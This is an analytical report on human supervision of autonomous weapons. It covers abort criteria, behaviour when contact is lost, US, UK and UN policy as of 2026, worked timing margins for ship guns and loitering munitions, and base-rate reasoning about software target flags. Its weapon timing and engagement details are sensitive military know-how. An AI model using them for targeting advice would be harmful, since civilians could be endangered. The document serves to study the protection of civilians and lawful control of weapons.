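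Limiting the number of engagements contains the damage from a repeated error. If the software mistakes tractors for launchers, a swarm without a limit may hit every tractor in a valley before anyone understands what is happening. An order that allows one strike and then requires a check gives people a chance to catch the error before a second tractor is hit. This limit is unsuitable for guns that defend a ship against missiles, because a gun that stops after five missiles leaves the crew defenceless against the sixth. The commander can instead restrict the sector of sky and the hours in which the guns operate, and have the system alert the crew if it fires unusually often.

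### Abort criteria

Abort criteria are conditions set before activation that require the operator to stop an engagement. For the munition over the road, they might include a child in or near the truck, a truck that has left the authorised area, a picture too poor to show who is inside, or a report of friendly troops nearby.

A good criterion describes something the operator can see or hear. "Stop if civilian harm would be excessive" only repeats the law, and leaves the operator to work out the military advantage in seconds. In a strike on a truck, the operator can apply "stop if more than two possible civilians are within 50 metres" much faster, because the commander has already weighed the value of destroying the truck against the danger to people nearby.

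Written criteria make it more likely that operators on different shifts will stop the same kinds of attack, and crews can rehearse applying them. They may also make operators less hesitant to intervene. An operator who followed the criteria in stopping an attack on a truck can point to the written order if a superior later complains that the truck was carrying ammunition.

No list of criteria can cover every case. An operator may let an attack on a funeral procession continue because the list doesn't mention funerals. An enemy who learns the criteria can have soldiers travel with civilians, which is unlawful but may stop an attack. If the criteria are so broad that they stop nearly every attack, operators may start to ignore them. The order should therefore keep the list short and say that the operator must stop the attack when a criterion is met and may also stop it for other good reasons.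 A ship's crew under missile attack needs an even shorter list, limited to what they can recognise in time, such as a friendly aircraft entering the sector.

Each criterion should also specify how much to stop. A child beside one truck is a reason to stop that engagement. If refugees have started using the road, the operator should end the whole mission. If a munition has just hit a tractor it classified as a launcher, the force should stop every munition with the same software until somebody finds out why.

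### Who may stop the weapon and who may restart it

When a force is attacking and can try again later, it makes sense to let anyone who sees a problem stop the weapon, including a soldier near the target or a lawyer watching the video. A mistaken stop then usually means only a missed target, but on a ship under attack it may mean losing the ship. Each additional person who can stop the guns makes a mistaken stop more likely, and each additional control gives an intruder another system to break into. A ship's commander may therefore reasonably let only the crew at the consoles stop the guns, provided that others can reach them at once.

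Restarting the weapon should generally be harder than stopping it. If the operator stopped the munition because of the tractor, the fault will still be there when someone restarts it. After a restart, the weapon can again select and engage targets by itself, so whoever orders the restart needs to check that the original assumptions about the area still hold. It is better not to leave this to an operator under pressure to finish the mission.

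A base under rocket fire can't wait for a senior officer to approve a restart, however. The commander can therefore authorise the operator in advance to restart the weapon under a stated condition, for example once the friendly helicopter that caused the stop has left the sector. If the cause of the stop is unknown, the operator must still ask. At a change of shift, the outgoing operator must also tell the next one whether the weapon is stopped and why, or the newcomer may switch it back on in good faith.

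### If contact is lost

Hills, weather, broken equipment or enemy jamming can cut the radio link to the weapon. The commander has to decide in advance what the weapon will do if this happens, because nobody can send it instructions once the link is lost. It could continue the mission, attack only a target that the operator had already checked, hold fire while it tries to reconnect, fly home, or destroy itself.

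There are good reasons to let a weapon continue after it loses its link. Links are likely to fail where the fighting is heaviest, and if every munition stopped when its link went down, the enemy could disable them all with a jamming transmitter. The limits on targets, area and time still apply without a link. Stopping can also be dangerous. A munition that falls may land on somebody, and one left unexploded in a field may kill a farmer months later. If an air-defence gun shuts down because a cable has broken, the people on the base are exposed to the next rocket.

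The commander may have accepted a broad target profile or a busy road in the target area only because an operator would be watching. Once the radio link to the weapon has failed, nobody can respond to a surrender or to a family driving into the area, or meet the requirement in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to cancel an attack that has become unlawful. Whatever cut the link may also have disturbed the satellite navigation that keeps the munition inside its area.

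In most cases, the commander can decide what the weapon should do if it loses contact by asking whether it would have been lawful and sensible to launch it at the same place and time if it had never had a link. For a missile aimed at a warship far out at sea, it probably would have been, so the missile may continue. For a munition hunting trucks on a road that refugees use, it would not, so the munition should hold fire as soon as it loses contact. A munition searching for a radar on a bare hill may continue only for as long as the commander's information about the hill remains reliable, which may be much less time than its fuel allows.

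If the operator checked a target just before the link failed, letting the munition finish its attack on that target is easier to defend than letting it look for another. The order should state how recent the check must be. A check made ten seconds earlier may be acceptable for a truck on an open road, but after ten minutes the truck may have picked up other passengers.

The weapon also needs a definition of lost contact. Links often drop for a second or two, and a munition that aborts at every gap will rarely complete a mission. But if it waits ten seconds before treating the link as lost, and its final dive takes eight, a link that fails at the start of the dive will not trigger the safeguard before the munition hits the truck. For a munition that accepts commands during the dive, the waiting time must therefore be well short of eight seconds.

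The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for weapons that people can deactivate in a timely manner "and/or" that can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a weapon with only a timer could meet the standard even if nobody could contact it. A timer limits how long the weapon remains dangerous, but it doesn't protect a family that arrives before it runs out.

### What national policies require

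Directive 3000.09 sets out American policy on pre-set limits. The January 2023 edition, which the White House has since told the Pentagon to update, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify which levels are appropriate. For a ship's guns, the judgment may consist mainly of choosing when to switch them on and which part of the sky to cover.

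The directive also requires testing and training that give sufficient confidence in how the weapon will behave. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small.

Suppose a munition is following a tank that drives out of the authorised area towards a village. Under the directive's rule on intended time and area, the munition has to break off or request instructions from the operator. Breaking off may mean losing the tank. Requesting instructions preserves the chance to attack, but it takes time and requires a working link, so the munition has to break off if contact has failed. The rule still allows a munition that has lost its link to attack if it can finish within the intended time and area, unless the commander has ordered otherwise.

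The directive gives no figures for time or area and relies on what the commander and operator intended. That is sensible for a policy that covers both ships' guns and drones, but it means the commander has to be specific. If the order defines the area only as "the valley", nobody can tell whether a tank on the far slope is inside the limit. The directive also requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and come with clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

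The United States also launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which more than 50 states have endorsed. The declaration is not legally binding, but it says that states should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to respond when a system shows unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating it. This clearly covers a munition that attacks tractors because of a software fault. It less clearly covers one that correctly recognises the shape of a truck full of refugees, since the munition is then behaving as its designers intended. A commander's abort criteria need to cover both cases.

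In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may supervise the weapon in real time or control it through settings they choose beforehand. Pre-set control suits a weapon that must react faster than a person can. Over a road with both military and civilian traffic, however, the settings would have to be so narrow that the weapon might find nothing to attack.

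China told the expert group in 2022 that one mark of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is that nobody can stop it once it has started, but listed this alongside others, including indiscriminate killing and the absence of human control throughout the mission. If a weapon must have all of these marks to be unacceptable, one that nobody can stop could still be acceptable. According to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at the US military academy, China's approach keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control and leaves ample room for interpretation.

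### What the United Nations expert group agreed

States came closest to a common standard on 4 September 2026, when the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report contains elements that states might later use in a treaty.

The chair summarised these elements at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include a requirement for control and human judgement so that forces comply with the international law applicable in armed conflict. The text specifies how people exercise that control and judgement, and it contains measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects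 in different circumstances.

The draft on the table at the start of the final week had dealt with most of what a commander must settle. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the meeting on 1 September, lists the main points:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack complies with legal obligations and ethical considerations;
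- limits on scale, types of target, time, space and the number of engagements;
- assurances that only a human can change the target and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Then several delegations demanded changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. It reports that the final version dropped ethical considerations and references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed the scope from all international law to IHL. Human Rights Watch does not list limits on area and time, or the ability to deactivate a weapon, among the deletions. Together with the chair's summary, this suggests that these provisions survived in some form, though possibly in weaker words.

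The deletion of predictability and reliability matters for pre-set limits because a limit protects people only if the weapon can be relied on to keep to it. The ICRC had called the requirement for adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions essential to meaningful human control. A smaller change affects operators. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the chair explained that his revised draft ensured that the weapon "can be understood" because understanding itself is difficult to ensure. A weapon can meet that standard even if the operator on duty doesn't understand it, so the commander still has to find out whether that operator does.

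Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. It had earlier regretted the loss of a paragraph that covered the manufacture of such weapons, among other matters. Austria still called the common understanding "no minor feat" and wanted states to use the text as the basis for negotiations.

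States that joined the consensus also disagree about what control means. A few hours before the group adopted the report, Turkey said that the text does not require constant direct control. It added, in the same United Nations transcript, that the text does not rule out autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. It also understood the passages containing "must" as restating obligations that each state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the text does not bind it to that treaty's rules on precautions.

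Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is an important way to ensure compliance with IHL, but that states should choose its specific forms and methods. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. This flexibility has some merit, since a ship's guns and a munition over a town need different controls. But it would also let two forces use the same kind of weapon over the same road, one with an abort button and the other with only a time limit set before launch, and both could claim to have human control.

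The Lieber Institute judged that the final report does little more than restate existing IHL. A commander who already follows that law may therefore find few new duties in it. The limits listed in the earlier drafts are still a useful checklist for national orders, whatever legal force states eventually give them.

### The limits the ICRC wants in a treaty

The ICRC welcomed the July 2026 draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two restrictions that go beyond existing law. The first would limit targets to objects that are military by nature. Earlier drafts had included a similar limit, but it was gone by July. The second would ban developing and using autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people.

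The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would use such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire them too.

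The ICRC's restrictions would remove the decisions that operators are least able to make in a few seconds, such as whether a man on the ground is surrendering or whether a truck carries soldiers. The operator would still have to watch for people near a tank. The restrictions would also exclude some lawful targets, including enemy soldiers and objects that are not military by nature, such as a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A military planner could object that an outpost facing a night assault might need a weapon that reacts faster than its guards. Against all these targets, a force could still use weapons for which a person chooses the target. Commanders can adopt both restrictions in their own orders without waiting for a treaty.

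### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty will not come soon. Before the Review Conference of the CCW in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating rules. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states favoured negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

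The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), but did not commit to binding rules. The conference's president said in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The same report, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

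The expert group is also to recommend what legal force the accord should have, and could propose a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, called the expert group's mandate "watered-down".

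Until states agree on further rules, commanders have to take their limits from existing law, national policy and their own force's orders. Those orders may differ within a coalition. If one country's munitions hold fire when they lose contact and another's continue, troops and aid workers in the area need to know which kind is overhead. The partners should compare these settings before either activates a weapon.

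## Whether there is time to intervene and whether the command will work

An operator who has the right to stop an attack may still be unable to do so. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a supervising operator needs situational awareness (an understanding of what is happening around the weapon), enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls. An operator who sees children in a truck and has ten seconds to intervene can't stop the attack if the radio link has failed.

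### The time test

A commander can work out before activation whether the operator is likely to have enough time to override the weapon. The operator has to notice the alert, understand what the weapon is about to attack, decide whether to stop it, and press the button. An override is possible only if these steps take less time than the interval between the alert and the last abort point, minus any delay in the system and the communications link.

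How much time the operator has to intervene depends largely on when the alert comes. If the display shows an object as soon as the radar detects it, the operator can start checking while the software is still tracking. If it shows only targets the weapon has already selected, most of that time may have passed.

A commander who assumes that people notice a danger as soon as it arises will overestimate the time left to intervene. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and narrowly missed another. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that commanders saw the danger too late to use "bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. Missteps, rushed training and failed equipment all contributed to the incident.

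The average crew's time is a poor guide too, because many operators will be slower. It is safer to use a time that nearly all of them can meet, measured in drills with the real display, with some drills held at the end of a long watch.

### An object approaching a ship

Suppose a ship's radar detects an object 20 km away, and the ship's gun opens fire at 2 km. If the object is a friendly aircraft, the operator has to stop the gun from firing before the aircraft covers the 18 km in between. The table allows 8 seconds for the system to establish a track and 20 seconds for the operator. All the figures are illustrative.

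| | Object at 300 m/s | Object at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover 18 km | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Less tracking | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Less the operator's time | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Margin | 32 seconds | minus 8 seconds |

At the lower speed, the operator finishes half a minute before the gun fires, but at the higher speed the operator finishes eight seconds after it fires.

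Published accounts suggest that these assumptions are reasonable. The National (2024) puts the speed of Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2 at about 300 metres per second. The closest comparison for the operator's time comes from Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer USS Carney, whose crew faced anti-ship ballistic missiles in the Red Sea. He told reporters that the whole process took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to detect the missile, judge whether it was inbound and within reach, and make sure nobody was on deck.

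If the operator in the example needed only nine seconds, the eight-second shortfall at the higher speed would become a three-second margin. But Robertson was describing a practised crew deciding to fire. An operator stopping an automatic gun may be quicker, because pressing a button is simple, or slower, because the operator has no reason to act until something looks wrong.

The detection distance is the more doubtful assumption. With detection at 10 km instead of 20, an object flying at 300 metres per second reaches the gun's firing distance in about 27 seconds, one second less than the system and the operator need. In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. Earlier missiles had got no closer than about eight miles, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*,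 which cites CNN. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers eight miles in about 43 seconds and one mile in about five.

Some guns leave even less time. Seaforces Online's *Goalkeeper CIWS* lists a reported time of 5.5 seconds from automatic detection to kill for the Dutch Goalkeeper gun against a missile at twice the speed of sound. The gun engages the missile at 1,500 metres and destroys it at 300. A missile at that speed covers roughly 3.7 km in 5.5 seconds, so the radar would have detected it about 4 km out. The operator would then have had less than four seconds before the gun engaged it, which is too short even for Robertson's fastest time.

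The operator has more time to stop the gun from firing at slower objects, which are also more likely to be aircraft. Airliners cruise at about 250 metres per second, and military aircraft often fly at similar speeds, so an object approaching at 300 metres per second could well be an aircraft. Very few aircraft, and no airliners, fly at 900 metres per second. A commander may therefore accept that nobody can stop the gun from firing at very fast objects, provided the gun's settings reliably separate them from slower ones.

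Crews can sometimes abort an attack later with a defensive missile than with a gun. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes the Sea Sparrow, a missile with automatic fire control that sailors man "only to intervene in automatic process". It takes between 6 and 25 seconds to reach its target at its best ranges, and it homes in on reflections from a radar beam that the ship keeps pointed at the target. The missile loses its guidance without that beam, so a crew could in principle spare an aircraft after launch by switching the beam off. They would have up to 25 seconds longer to intervene than a gun crew, but only six if the aircraft is close.

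### A munition diving on a truck

The loitering munition over the road flies much more slowly, but it starts its attack from much closer. Suppose it begins its dive 1,500 metres from the truck at 60 metres per second, and its last abort point is 300 metres from the truck. It covers the 1,200 metres between those points in 20 seconds. If the link adds a two-second delay, the operator has 18 seconds. If a careful look at the truck and its surroundings takes 15 seconds, the operator has three seconds left.

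These figures are also assumptions, and small changes to them can determine whether there is time to intervene. At 100 metres per second, the dive leaves only ten seconds, which isn't enough for one check. A force should replace each figure with measurements from its own munition, including the distance at which an abort command still works in a strong tailwind.

The delay includes the time the video takes to reach the operator and the time the command takes to reach the munition. A force that measures only the command delay will overestimate how long the operator has to intervene. If the video is one second old, the munition is already 60 metres closer to the truck than it appears.

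*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, puts the delay between an operator's decision and its execution at anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the type of link and how much data it carries. With a delay of 20 seconds, the operator in the example would have no time to intervene. Sending still pictures instead of video might shorten the delay, but a still picture may not show whether a figure beside the truck is walking towards it or away.

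Military links are also less dependable than civilian ones. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists limited bandwidth, delay and unstable signals among the difficulties of operating robots in war. A delay that averages two seconds can sometimes rise to ten, so for the time test the commander should use the longest delay the crew can expect in the area and set the munition to treat any longer delay as lost contact.

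### How many weapons one operator can supervise

Suppose five munitions start diving on five trucks at once. The operator still has 18 seconds and each check takes 15, so there is time to check only one truck. The other four munitions will strike unless the operator stops them without checking their targets. Checking all five trucks would leave less than four seconds for each, which may be enough to spot a red cross on a roof but not to work out who is sitting under a tarpaulin.

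The force could instead start the dives 15 seconds apart, so that the operator finishes one check just as the next dive begins. But the first munition hits its truck after 25 seconds, and the soldiers in the remaining trucks may scatter. The force could also make the munitions circle for a minute and show the operator all five targets before they dive. That gives the operator 78 seconds for checks that take 75. But a munition would then hit the first truck about 70 seconds after the operator checked it, and by then people may have climbed in or out.

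A force could also program the munitions to break off their attack unless the operator has approved their targets. This protects the people in the trucks best, but it is no longer supervised operation. A single button that stops all five munitions doesn't help the operator find out which of the four unchecked trucks is carrying civilians.

Boulanin and colleagues argue that one person cannot effectively watch the weapon's targeting, its surroundings and its technical condition all at once, so several people with clearly defined roles should do so. They cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which requires one person for each vehicle and one for each payload, plus a safety officer. Five munitions with one payload each would therefore need eleven people. A crew that is too small will miss errors, but one that is too large is hard to coordinate and exposes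 people to danger unnecessarily.

Few forces are likely to assign eleven people to five cheap munitions. The formula also doesn't account for time, so a crew that follows it may still not finish in 18 seconds. If the person watching the surroundings sees a child but has to tell a colleague to press the button, the conversation uses up part of the margin. Each of them should therefore have a working abort control.

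Hepworth and colleagues expect the opposite trend, with more robots for each human. They argue that the human role is moving from control to command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves the details to subordinates, including machines. They see the demand for meaningful human control as micromanagement that gives up military advantages. Their model may suit a search for enemy positions, where a mistake wastes time. In an attack on trucks, however, a commander who has only set the purpose and limits has not checked any particular truck. A force that adopts this model should not claim that the commander can veto each strike.

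### What an abort does to the munition

After an abort, a munition may climb away and circle, fly to a set place, crash on open ground or blow itself up, depending on its design. In the example, the last abort point is 300 metres from the truck, five seconds before impact. If the munition can only swerve, it will come down near the road, possibly among the people the operator was trying to protect. The crew therefore needs to know before launch which way the munition turns, how much room it needs and what is in that area. If there is a school to the east of the road and a field to the west, the munition must turn west or attack from another direction.

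A munition that self-destructs in the air may be safer than one that lands with a live warhead, but its fragments still fall. They hardly matter over open desert, but self-destruction over a crowded market could do more harm than letting the munition fly on to an empty field. The best choice may change during the flight, so an operator who has time should be able to choose whether the munition climbs away or self-destructs, while an operator with two seconds needs a single button with a preset result.

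A munition that climbs away after an abort can usually attack again. That helps if the operator only wanted a second look at a truck, but the truck still matches the target profile, so the software may select it again a minute later. The abort command should therefore block attacks on that truck until a person lifts the block. Blocking attacks on a location isn't enough, because the truck can drive on. If the software cannot keep track of one truck among several, the operator should stop the munition from attacking anything.

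An operator who stops a gun's burst too early could leave a damaged missile still heading for the ship. Seaforces Online notes that a damaged supersonic missile may still have enough momentum to hit the ship, so the gun has to detonate the warhead or destroy the missile completely. But if the object is a friendly jet, stopping the burst at any point may save the pilot.

If an operator switches off an entire air-defence system that takes 40 seconds to restart, a missile flying at 300 metres per second travels 12 km during the restart. Blocking fire only in one sector or on one track avoids most of this risk. Before switching off the whole system, the operator needs to know how long a restart takes and whether anything else is approaching.

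The operator also has to know whether an abort command has worked. The munition should send back a confirmation, but this takes time. If the operator sends the command just before the last abort point, the confirmation will arrive too late to try again. Crews should aim to decide early enough for a second attempt. Forces should test the abort function at the distances and under the jamming they expect in use. The abort function should not depend on the software that selects targets, because a fault in that software could then disable the abort function too.

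### What the display must show

Puscas (2022) writes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that people supervising a weapon through screens and controls must be able to observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and influence it. An interface that lacks either a working display or a reliable abort button meets only part of this standard.

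Puscas also uses a common three-level model of situational awareness, in which the operator perceives what is there, understands what it means, and projects what will happen next. Over the road, this means seeing a truck and two small figures, recognising them as children walking home, and predicting that they will be beside the truck when the munition strikes.

The display has to show the object the weapon detected, preferably in a live picture as well as a symbol. It should indicate why the object matched the target profile, for example "shape of utility truck, warm engine", so that the operator can see that the match does not take the passengers into account. It should also show the likely reach of the blast and what is near the target, including known hospitals and friendly troops. And it should count down to the last abort point, with the delay already subtracted, because a countdown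 to impact would encourage the operator to wait too long.

Too much explanation can be as harmful as too little. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain a system's reasoning add complexity, which can weaken human control. A page of technical measurements may help an engineer after the mission, but an operator with 18 seconds needs the two or three facts that could change the decision. However, many specialists consulted or cited by Puscas think that a tidy display may only hide complexity from its users. For instance, a single green light for "valid target" is quick to read, but it doesn't show whether the software identified a tank or just something warm and rectangular.

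According to Puscas, studies of drone operators on reconnaissance missions found that they wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it where they needed it without having to steer the aircraft. Boulanin and colleagues similarly advise designers to let operators concentrate on their main task instead of on moving the machine. They also suggest showing how accurate the information is likely to be, perhaps with colours, and adapting the display to the operator's experience and surroundings, since someone in a bouncing vehicle needs larger controls than someone at a desk.

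Even with a good display, an operator will not stay alert for hours. Puscas calls it unreasonable to expect people to stay vigilant while a machine does the work, and one expert she interviewed said it is hard to make sense of a sudden event after a long period in which nothing happens, however good the interface. Prompts to check the system's status may help. A think tank within the British Ministry of Defence recommends giving operators something definite to search for, or anomalies to explore. An operator watching the road could look for civilians while waiting. This would keep the operator involved and save time once a munition selects a truck.

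### Signs that the weapon is outside its tested conditions

A speaker at the 2016 ICRC meeting explained that every autonomous weapon relies on a model of the surroundings in which it is meant to work. If the surroundings differ from the model, the weapon's behaviour becomes unpredictable. Puscas therefore recommends that the interface indicate the automation's limits as well as its current mode. Before the mission, the crew should know those limits in concrete terms, such as the heaviest rain, the thickest smoke and the types of terrain in which the munition was tested.

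Some warning signs are visible during the mission. The software may keep switching between "truck" and "launcher" for the same object, or lose it and find it again every few seconds. The camera may show an empty field where the radar detects a vehicle. The munition's reported position may jump by 200 metres, which suggests that somebody is interfering with its navigation. If the weapon identifies 30 launchers in a valley where intelligence officers expected two, it has probably encountered something its designers did not foresee, although the officers may have been wrong.

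The system itself should report some of these problems. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 technical standards, reports and research papers on people who work with robots. Examples include notifying the human when the system lacks the data to make a recommendation, and entering a safe mode or raising an alert when the robot fails. The sources cover fields such as aviation and spaceflight, where a safe mode often means stopping, and designers of a ship's gun cannot simply copy that rule.

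An operator over the road who sees such a sign should suspend the attack and, if it persists, end the mission. A gun crew with an unreliable radar picture can't hold fire as easily, because they could lose the ship. They may have to narrow the sector or choose targets by hand. If there isn't time for either, the captain needs to have decided beforehand whether the gun stays on.

### When supervision is real and when it is nominal

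Supervision is real if the operator can understand the particular attack, has more time than the decision takes, and has a control that will stop the weapon. Otherwise it is nominal, because the person at the console cannot change the outcome. If five munitions dive at once and the operator has time to check only one target, supervision is real for that munition and nominal for the other four.

When supervision is nominal, a commander should plan the attack as if nobody were watching, as with a munition that may lose its link. The commander should activate the weapon only if the limits on targets, area and time provide enough protection by themselves. A nominal operator can still switch a gun off after it has fired at the wrong aircraft, but the commander can't rely on that operator to save the aircraft.

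An important objection to relying on decisions made in advance comes from Boulanin and colleagues, who hold that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control when a force uses the weapon in a specific attack. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, a commentary on their report, concludes that weapons may need to work at human speed. This is right for the munition over the road. Making it circle for another minute uses some fuel and may lose a target, but it gives the operator time to look into the truck.

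If a ship's gun had to wait for a human to react, the fastest missiles would get through. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the US Navy built its close-in weapons for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". The operator has even less influence when several missiles arrive together. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, reports that the Goalkeeper tracks up to 30 targets, engages the four most urgent and picks the next one automatically. The Goalkeeper is thought to be able to handle two pairs of low-flying missiles only five seconds apart.

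The objection is strongest against decisions made long before the attack, such as a target profile that engineers wrote years earlier without knowing where the ship would sail. It is weaker against a captain who checks the evening's air traffic, confirms where friendly aircraft are flying, and switches the gun on for one sector and one hour. That captain is judging a particular situation, even though no missile has appeared yet. If an airliner is due to cross the sector at half past eight, the captain has to close the sector before the airliner arrives, because the operator may not be able to stop the gun once it has selected the aircraft.

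## How far to trust the machine's identification against one's own

An operator who has time to check a target may still disagree with the software about what it is. Suppose a loitering munition is searching a road for mobile rocket launchers, which look much like lorries once their crews cover the tubes. The software flags a vehicle as a launcher, but the operator thinks it is a civilian lorry. In tests the software detected 95% of launchers, and the operator knows that people do worse. That alone does not justify deferring to the software, because a detection rate does not measure how likely this vehicle is to be a launcher.

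### What an accuracy figure leaves out

The 95% is the share of launchers that the software flags. The operator needs to know the chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher, which also depends on how often the software flags other vehicles (the false-positive rate) and what share of the vehicles on the road are launchers (the base rate).

Suppose the software flags 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles, all of them civilian. If 1,000 vehicles use the road and 20 of them are launchers, the software flags 19 launchers and about 20 civilian vehicles, so a flagged vehicle has a 49% chance of being a launcher. If 500 are launchers, it flags 475 launchers and 10 civilian vehicles, and the chance rises to 98%.

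The general formula is Bayes' rule, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to systems that flag people as suspects:

P(launcher | flag) = s × b / (s × b + q × (1 − b))

Here s is the share of launchers that the software flags, q is the share of other vehicles that it flags, and b is the base rate.

People often neglect the base rate, even when they have relevant training. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women screened have cancer, so only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Doctors often put that last figure at 80%. Some researchers recommend using counts instead of percentages, so a commander could tell the crew that about one vehicle in 50 on this road is a launcher.

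The Patriot air-defence system's record in Iraq in 2003 shows how much the base rate matters. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly destroyed them all. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriots also fired on two of those aircraft, killing three crew members. Friendly flights so outnumbered missiles that, although the system misidentified only a tiny fraction of them, two of these 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

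According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the US Army later required crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, but crews typically engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The rule helps only if the software classifies an aircraft as an aircraft, and in 2003 it had classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile.

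A commander has to estimate the base rate from intelligence, which may be wrong. Just Security cites an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal into more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017, which found that one strike in five had killed civilians. That was more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, and many of the deaths appeared to result from flawed or outdated intelligence. People chose those targets, but a force that misjudges who is on a road will also misjudge how likely a flag from its software is to be correct.

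The crew can check the estimate of how common launchers are against how often the software flags a vehicle. The software mistakenly flags about 2 civilian vehicles in 100, so if 1 vehicle in 50 is a launcher, it should flag about 4 vehicles in 100 overall. If it flags only 2 in 100, there may be no launchers on the road.

### When the operator disagrees

Suppose operators in tests correctly identified 80% of launchers and 80% of civilian vehicles. On the road with few launchers, such an operator would judge about 4 of the 19 flagged launchers to be civilian, along with about 16 of the 20 flagged civilian vehicles. If the operator thinks a flagged vehicle is civilian, the chance that it is a launcher therefore falls from 49% to about 20%. On the road where half the vehicles are launchers, it falls only from 98% to about 92%. The operator's judgment that a flagged vehicle is civilian is therefore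 probably right on the first road but probably wrong on the second, even though the operator and the software are equally accurate on both.

These figures overstate the value of the operator's second look, because they are correct only if the operator and the software make mistakes independently. If both use the same video, a lorry carrying drainpipes under a tarpaulin may fool both. The operator's 80% also comes from tests on all kinds of vehicles, whereas the civilian vehicles the software flags are the ones that look most like launchers. Suppose the operator is right about only 60% of flagged vehicles.

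| Chance that the vehicle is a launcher | 1 vehicle in 50 is a launcher | Half are launchers |
|---|---|---|
| The software flags it | 49% | 98% |
| The operator, right 80% of the time, thinks it is civilian | 20% | 92% |
| The operator, right 60% of the time, thinks it is civilian | 39% | 97% |

A less accurate operator's agreement with the software is also weaker evidence. If the operator on the first road agrees that the vehicle is a launcher, the chance that it is one rises to 80% with the more accurate operator but only to 59% with the less accurate one. A force can find out which figure is closer to the truth by testing its operators on vehicles the software has already flagged.

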